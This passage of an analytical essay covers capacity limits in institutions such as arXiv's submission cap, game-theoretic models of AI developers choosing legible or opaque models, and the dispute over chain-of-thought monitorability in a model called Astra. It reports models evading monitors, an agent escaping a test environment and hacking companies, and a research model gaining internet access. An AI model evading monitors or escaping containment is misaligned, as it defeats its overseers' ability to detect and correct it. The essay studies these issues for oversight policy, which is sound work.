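An objection to this account is that technology was only one cause of the trap. Farmers campaigned for decades to get the railways regulated, and Caputo acknowledges that politics also shaped the later reforms. If some procedures survive because they benefit powerful groups, making them easier to understand won't remove them. Caputo gives the example of tax software companies, which have lobbied against simpler tax filing.

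Capability and accountability can also decline together. Caputo argues that this has happened recently, as accumulated procedures made agencies slower and harder to follow. An institution can therefore let its work become more complex without gaining any capability. AI might make this worse, because people can use it to write comments to an agency as easily as the agency can use it to read them.

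### arXiv's submission cap

arXiv already has this problem. Volunteer moderators check whether each paper fits its subject category and meets basic scholarly standards. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two.

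Before AI, the time needed to write a paper limited how many one person could submit, and moderators had to restrict only the few who far exceeded the usual rate. 闻乐 (2026), a Chinese technology journalist, describes how the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool to write a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment that had never taken place. At that speed, a person could produce 400 papers in the 360 minutes that the example reviewer needs to judge 30 items.

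On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and kept an older limit of three active submissions at a time. 闻乐 explains that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, because moderators have already spent time on them, and that submitting in another subject doesn't raise the limit. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines, but a paper counts only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors.

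Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, while average growth over the previous two years had been about 2.8% a month. One month is too short a period to judge the policy, and the number might have risen further without it. But the total could keep rising even if everyone obeyed the rule, because the cap guarantees only that:

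submissions per month ≤ 2 × number of people who submit

A limit on papers per person limits the total only if something also limits the number of people submitting. At two papers each, 21,076 people could submit October's total, and twice as many could submit 84,304. arXiv has some control over the number of submitters because in January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author (Gault, 2026).

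Co-authors can also take turns submitting, so five people who work together can submit ten papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. The cap also doesn't limit how long or difficult a paper is. Some authors had been splitting single studies into several thin papers, and the cap gives them a reason to combine these again. Combined papers would probably save moderators time, because they could assess each study once, but would help much less if moderators had to verify every result.

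The cap is better suited to sharing moderators' time fairly. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors took up a disproportionate amount of that time by submitting many low-quality papers. Other people's papers could wait days or weeks. Suppose 200 people had each been submitting ten papers a month. The cap would cut their total from 2,000 to 400, freeing about 4% of the places in September's queue for everyone else. Total submissions could still rise if more people each sent one paper, so October's record doesn't show that the cap failed to make the queue fairer. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what rate is reasonable for authors who use AI.

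### Enforcement, cost and displaced demand

The three institutions differed in what they controlled, who paid for it and where the excess work could go:

| | Air traffic control | Government agencies | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules control | Aircraft in a sector at one time | How agencies make and justify decisions | Submissions per person per month |
| Who enforces them | FAA traffic managers, before an overload | Mainly courts, after someone sues | arXiv, when someone submits a paper |
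| Who bears most of the cost | Airlines and passengers, through delays and detours | Agencies, and people who cannot afford to take part | Authors with many papers or a deadline |
| Where excess demand can go | Another route or time, still under FAA control | Largely nowhere, so work and procedures pile up | Co-authors, the next month or another website |

The FAA's limit fits the problem best because it applies to the total work that reaches one team at one time. A flight that detours around a busy sector has to pass through others that have their own limits. The FAA can also make other people wait to protect its controllers, and an airline can't avoid the delay by choosing a competing air traffic authority.

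Nobody was responsible for keeping the overall complexity of government agencies manageable. Courts reviewed individual decisions, often years later, and each new requirement could seem reasonable on its own. The people who could spend the most on lawsuits also had reasons to keep some of the procedures. The burden grew gradually and was spread across many people, which made it easier to tolerate than a queue of delayed aircraft.

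arXiv controls what enters its system, as the FAA does, but it sets its limit per submitter instead of per moderator. It could instead estimate that its moderators can assess, say, 30,000 papers a month and make the rest wait. At September's rate, more than 10,000 papers would join the queue every month, including many good ones. The queue would grow indefinitely unless authors submitted less, so arXiv would need some way of deciding which papers to refuse. The cap avoids that decision but leaves the total uncontrolled.

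A company that allows each employee to run ten agents has the same gap in its rules, because fifty employees could run 500 agents and send all the work to one reviewer. Following the FAA's approach, the company would measure how much work each reviewer can handle, predict when the agents' work will exceed that capacity, and delay new tasks before they start. It could enforce this among its own staff, but it could not stop customers from taking their work to a rival developer with looser limits.

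## Do developers keep to the limit when rivals do not?

A developer that keeps its models readable may have to sell a less capable or more expensive product than a rival that does not. Customers can then switch, so each developer's best choice may depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the study of such choices, helps show when developers would keep to a limit voluntarily and when they would need a rule.

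### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between a legible model and a more efficient opaque one. The table shows the result for one developer, counting its sales and its share of the harm from undetected faults. The numbers are invented.

| Developer's choice | Result if the rival is legible | Result if the rival is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | 45 | 20 |
| Opaque | 55 | 30 |

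If the rival is legible, a developer that turns opaque takes some of the rival's customers and gets 55 instead of 45. If the rival is already opaque, turning opaque wins customers back and gets the developer 30 instead of 20. Each developer gains 10 by turning opaque whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both turn opaque and get 30 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had stayed legible.

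A penalty for opacity prevents this outcome if it is greater than 10. With a penalty of 12, a lone opaque developer gets 43, which is less than the 45 it would get by staying legible. Two opaque developers get 18 each, and either could get 20 by becoming legible again. Both therefore stay legible, and neither is penalized. But if inspectors have only a one-in-four chance of noticing opacity, the penalty has to exceed 40. The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only one of them faces it, that developer stays legible and gets 20, while its rival turns opaque and gets 55.

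The developers need no penalty if opacity wins less of the market than in the original game. Suppose a lone opaque developer gets 40 and its legible rival gets 35. Turning opaque now lowers a developer's result from 45 to 40 if the rival is legible, and from 35 to 30 if the rival is opaque, so both do better by staying legible, and they get 45 each. The combined result when only one developer is opaque is still 75. With that total, a developer gains from turning opaque only if a lone opaque developer ends up more than 15 ahead of its rival. That lead was 35 in the original game and is 5 in this one.

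Customers could narrow that lead by preferring agents whose work they can audit, as banks and hospitals might. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the lead would be.

Developers also release new models repeatedly, so a rival can respond. Suppose they play the original game many times, each round counts for 80% as much as the one before, and a developer that discovers its rival's opacity becomes opaque permanently. A developer that hides its opacity for four rounds gains about 30 and then loses about 31, so it ends up slightly worse off than if it had stayed legible. If it hides its opacity for five rounds, it gains about 34 and then loses about 25, so it comes out ahead. Quick detection can therefore keep both developers legible even without a fine.

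### Published models of AI races

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's progress is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the most progress wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

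The model also includes enmity, a number from 0 to 1 for how much a team dislikes losing to a rival whose AI is safe. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know each other's skill, the leading team chooses:

safety = lead in skill / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader sets its safety level at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win by setting its own level just below 0.4. Winning would be worth nearly 0.4 to the second team and losing 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would cut safety to win. When the leader is at 0.4, the second team no longer gains by doing this. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2.

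Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. Information about rivals' skill can also increase it, because teams that know they are narrowly ahead or behind have more reason to cut precautions. Disclosure rules that reveal skill could therefore increase the danger. Knowing how careful a rival is could instead reduce it, as in the repeated game.

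The model assumes a single race with one winner, and a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. In ordinary competition between AI companies, several can sell models at once and a company that falls behind can recover. The assumptions fit better if a developer expects AI to take over AI research and give the leader a permanent advantage. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company focuses on such self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also said he did not think greatly accelerating research was the right collective choice, so the situation he describes is close to a prisoner's dilemma.

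Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han and colleagues let development take many rounds. In short races, developers who ignored safety won at society's expense. In long ones, some risk-taking benefited society under some conditions, and penalizing every risky choice could then do more harm than good.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that rivals will cooperate. The other four correspond to numbers in the two-developer game: a better result when everyone cooperates (the 45), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (the 20), a smaller gain from defecting alone (the 55) and a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 30).

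Trust matters if a developer would prefer to match its rival. It makes no difference in the original game, where a developer does better by being opaque whatever its rival does. Suppose instead that a lone opaque developer gets 40 and its legible rival gets 20, with the other results unchanged. A developer then does better by matching its rival, getting 45 rather than 40 if the rival is legible and 30 rather than 20 if the rival is opaque. It will choose legibility only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so a false rumour could be enough to make both turn opaque.

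### The 2025 appeal

Researchers at rival companies tried to establish this kind of trust in July 2025. According to TNW (2026), around forty of them, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). Pachocki was a co-author, as were Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who later took the other side in the argument about Astra.

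*Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and discussed latent reasoning as one development that could make written reasoning less useful. It set no minimum level of monitorability, and the companies did not agree to inspections or penalties. The paper may have made opacity more damaging to a developer's reputation, but a developer could follow its recommendation by considering the loss of monitorability and then accepting it for better performance.

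### What is confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, or looping a model's layers. Hashim points out that the claim came from one anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development.

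Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used recurrent depth in only part of the model, and that the technique can reduce the computing power needed for each request at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of frontier models. Lower cost is a plausible commercial motive, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI chose the technique because of a particular rival.

OpenAI has confirmed less than this. Pachocki replied within a day that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to the same statement. TNW also mentions reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company deliberately limited the visibility of the model's outputs to improve its capabilities.

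A factor of two leaves room for some looping. A 60-layer model that ran 20 of its layers four times for each token would pass through 40 + 80 = 120 layers, twice as many as without the loops. But the figure rules out the hundreds of latent steps that could replace most written reasoning. This is reassuring if true, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and no outsider appears to have checked the comparison.

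Pachocki said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. His fear is reasonable in the game where developers want to match each other, because a rival that wrongly believed OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning might do the same. Publishing a depth figure was one way to correct that belief, but a rival had to trust that OpenAI's figure was accurate.

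### Critics and defenders

Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His main worry, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), was that developers would scale up the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in their internal numbers. Shlegeris said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor, but that OpenAI could now greatly increase the recurrence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

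Greenblatt also said that he and the other investigators of the Hugging Face incident had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

Several people thought the first reactions went too far. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was not very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but thought a gradual move to many loops would be dangerous. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who co-led the 2025 appeal and then worked at OpenAI, said Astra was harder to monitor because it was more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes".

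Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected more fundamentally that written reasoning was always too fragile to be a basis for long-term safety, so developers should not treat keeping it legible as a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers should not break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, when nothing can replace it. Shavit's argument is stronger for the near future, because investigators and monitors use written reasoning now. Achiam's argument is a good reason to develop other methods, but it doesn't show that developers can safely lose this one before those methods are ready.

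On the evidence available at the time, the critics had a stronger case about the direction of development than about Astra itself. A developer that has built the tools to train looped models can add more loops later, and each increase may look small compared with the last. Hashim reports that some people therefore wanted companies to reject any step that traded monitorability for performance. This rule is simple, but it would also forbid a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in safety.

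### Later evidence about Astra

Astra's system card confirmed that monitorability had fallen, whatever the cause. It included results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model before release. Without writing out any working, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent figure was 3.6 minutes. Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of AISI's samples, compared with 48% for Sol. People could generally understand what Astra wrote, but its style was more compressed and it used more unclear phrases.

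AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It warned that its estimate of 30.9 minutes might be too high if similar problems had appeared in the training data, and it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. Its later estimate of about 40 minutes, reported in December, suggests that the large jump was not a one-off, though repeating the test does not by itself rule out help from the training data.

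OpenAI's own tests are partly reassuring. Astra was better than Sol at avoiding detection when instructed to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. When the researchers gave it secret mathematics problems that required written reasoning, a monitor that saw the full record always noticed. Overseers therefore still have a good chance of catching plans that require a lot of reasoning. They are less protected against harmful actions that require little reasoning, and Astra can do more than Sol without writing anything down.

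The cause of the decline is harder to establish. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes between two successive models is more than three doublings. Redwood Research had previously found that a similar measure doubled about once a year, so an increase this large would have taken about three years on the earlier trend. This suggests that something besides steady improvement contributed, which could be recurrent depth, new training data or a much better pre-trained model.

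OpenAI's published findings have also changed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' control over their reasoning quickly decreased with more training after pre-training and with longer reasoning. OpenAI's November forecast instead listed reinforcement learning among the things that could increase that control. The forecast's finding about architecture and unwritten reasoning makes architecture harder to dismiss as a cause in general, but it does not show that recurrence caused Astra's decline. OpenAI could test this directly by training and comparing two otherwise similar models, one with recurrence and one without.

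Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training lets them do more without writing out their reasoning. He does not give recurrence as a reason. He hopes new training methods and monitors with access to models' internals will help.

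If Pachocki is right, the two-developer game leaves out part of the problem. In the game, opacity is a separate choice from capability, but a developer might lose legibility simply by building a more capable model. Banning recurrence would not prevent that loss. Requiring a minimum level of measured monitorability would cover every cause of lost legibility, but it could force developers to slow their progress on capability. That would be a much greater sacrifice than giving up recurrence and would give rivals a larger lead.

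OpenAI has promised a minimum of this kind, saying it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI did not explain how it might define the limit. Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell how close Astra already is to the limit, and rivals cannot adopt the same one.

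OpenAI did extend monitoring for misbehaviour when it released Astra, to all external use in which the model operates tools, and this takes significant computing power. But monitoring mainly strengthens the overseer. The company still released Astra although it was harder to monitor than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that a developer will accept lower legibility for a more capable model, even after its leading researchers have publicly warned against losing legibility.

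### Pauses and withheld models

Developers have sometimes stopped work without waiting for rivals. OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new safeguards and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a larger stoppage, in which the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

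OpenAI now trains models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases and reviews at three stages, before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. These reviews could enforce a limit on complexity if a model had to be monitorable enough to pass. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, so a further decline in monitorability should make a case harder to write. But OpenAI both writes the cases and decides whether they are good enough.

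The pause lasted 11 days. It shows that a leading developer will pause briefly after a serious failure, even though competitors can use that time to catch up. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a permanent disadvantage. The developer was also responding to a containment failure, and a company may find it easier to stop when a model has reached the internet than when its reasoning is gradually getting harder to read.

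Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

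Keeping a powerful model off the market gives up revenue, so this could be costly restraint. But the developer may still use the model to write code and help design its successor. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In the game, the developer would lose some of the sales that make up its payoff of 55 but keep much of its research advantage. Axios was reporting what employees believed, and staff disagreed over whether the problem could be fixed or training should stop. Neither company had announced a lasting commitment to withhold models like these.

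Pachocki expects more slowdowns. In September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have shared safety standards. But he also gives a reason to continue, which is that defenders will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI. A developer could use this argument to justify staying ahead indefinitely, and Pachocki warns against making it an excuse for recklessness.

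Failures at one company may also make restraint more attractive to the others. O'Keefe and Winter list incidents in 2026 involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including a Gemini agent that broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. If customers and governments respond to such incidents by distrusting all developers, the result when everyone is opaque falls below 30. That lower result alone would not stop a developer from becoming opaque first, unless it expected to bear enough of the loss itself.

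### Verified disclosure of architectures

Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) nine days after the first report about Astra. In it, Redwood asks developers to disclose the approximate opaque serial depth of their models (how far the models can reason without writing) and to have an independent evaluator verify the figures, which would give rivals better evidence than a company's word.

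The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes. A rule that covered only released models would miss an opaque one that a company used for its own research. Early reporting would also let a company drop an unsuitable design before spending heavily on it.

Evaluators could check a developer's claims without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Many people at a company are likely to know roughly how its models work, so hiding a false figure would require many of them to stay silent. The Astra report came from one person who spoke up. Interviews are still weaker evidence than inspecting the model, especially if employees fear for their jobs or own shares in the company.

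Redwood Research also wants companies to publish evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run their own experiments. The experts would test whether a model could complete a forbidden side task without being detected, first with simple instructions and then with stronger prompting or further training. This would help catch models that seem easy to monitor only because nobody has tried hard enough to make them hard to monitor. Companies would also publish their policy on trading monitorability for performance and, ideally, how much research effort they put into designs that could weaken monitorability.

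Measuring depth alone would not be enough, because agents could exchange internal numbers in ways that add little depth, and a model's unwritten reasoning can improve without any change in architecture. Redwood Research therefore suggests also comparing the gain in what a model can do without written reasoning with the gain in its overall ability. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published perplexity scores for their pre-trained models, which shows that companies will sometimes release technical figures that rivals can use.

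There is also a precedent for outside review in Redwood Research's assessment of OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought, but that review was possible because OpenAI chose to cooperate. Otherwise, outsiders have little to examine. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from users since its first reasoning model. According to Pachocki, this is mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable. In AISI's tests, the summaries OpenAI provides instead were missing from up to 80% of some long records.

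Disclosure does not penalise opacity, so in the original game played once, both developers would publish accurate figures and still turn opaque. Disclosure does help when developers want to match each other, because an accurate report can make a developer more than two-thirds confident that its rival is keeping to the limit. It also helps in the repeated game: if each round lasts two months, a report every six months would reveal opacity within three rounds, before it became profitable.

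### Agreements between companies

After the Astra report, several researchers, including some at OpenAI, called for a shared commitment to avoid models that cannot be monitored. A useful agreement would set a maximum depth or a minimum monitorability score, define how to measure it, and specify what happens when someone violates it, none of which the 2025 appeal did.

A joint agreement could assure each company that it would not be restricting itself alone. But it would bind only the companies that joined, and any of them might leave if a rival outside the agreement gained ground. Agreements between competitors on what to build may also raise problems under competition law. Companies could instead make similar public commitments separately, but these would be easier to change.

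Compliance would be easiest to measure for companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model. Redwood Research has already calculated the depth of several such models, including Chinese ones, without needing their developers' permission. A company that keeps its weights secret would have to give evaluators access. But a Chinese developer whose architecture everyone can inspect may still have no interest in joining an agreement led by American companies.

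### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Governments can impose limits that companies would not accept voluntarily. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context.

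This is close to requiring that a system stay within its overseers' capacity. A company whose staff could not follow what a high-risk agent was doing would have trouble showing that they could oversee it effectively. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so an American developer and its Chinese rival would face the same duty there.

However, the duty covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or meant for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A general coding agent might not be covered, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. Providers of general-purpose models are subject to separate rules, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with them.

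Article 14 also does not set a maximum depth or require a readable chain of thought. A provider might argue that good tests, narrow permissions and a stop button make oversight effective. This would be right for some tasks, such as those whose results a computer can check. But regulators would need the expertise to tell those tasks from others, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that European governments currently struggle to provide it. The paper also describes the Act's approach to oversight as poorly suited to systems intended to work largely without people.

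Another problem is that the high-risk duties have been delayed. In June 2026 the Council of the EU approved moving their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such a fine could outweigh the gain from opacity in a single European product, but perhaps not the gain from a better model sold everywhere, especially if regulators seldom detect breaches.

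### The American bills

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it might do little about a model that was hard to monitor but had not been found dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the regulator made monitorability a condition of approval, no company could gain American customers by ignoring it. But approval at release would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

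The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see internal models and check claims about architecture that outsiders currently have to take on trust. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Like the penalty in the game, liability would make a developer pay for more of the harm that opacity causes. Most measures would take 18 months to start, so even a bill passed immediately would have little effect before the middle of 2028.

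| Measure | Which developers it would bind | What others could verify |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own limit and reviews | OpenAI only | Very little, since it has published no figure for the limit |
| Redwood Research's proposal | Those that volunteer | Depth and monitorability, through interviews and outside tests |
| Industry agreement | Those that join | Whatever the agreement lets evaluators see |
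| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Whether people can oversee the finished system |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers under US law, if passed | Results of evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | Developers that release advanced models in the US, if passed | Models submitted for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | AI companies under US law, if passed | Internal models as well, through resident evaluators |

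Of the measures that would set a rule for rivals or check that they follow it, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to doing both, but its future is the least certain. Redwood Research's proposal could start much sooner and would supply figures that a later law could use. Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading developer, has called for mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

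An American law would still not cover developers that neither operate nor sell in the United States. Whether American companies could keep to the limit without falling behind those developers depends on how far ahead they are. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader can choose full safety and still win if its advantage in skill is at least as large as its enmity, meaning how much it would mind a rival winning. A leader with a small advantage has to cut its precautions or persuade its rivals to keep theirs.
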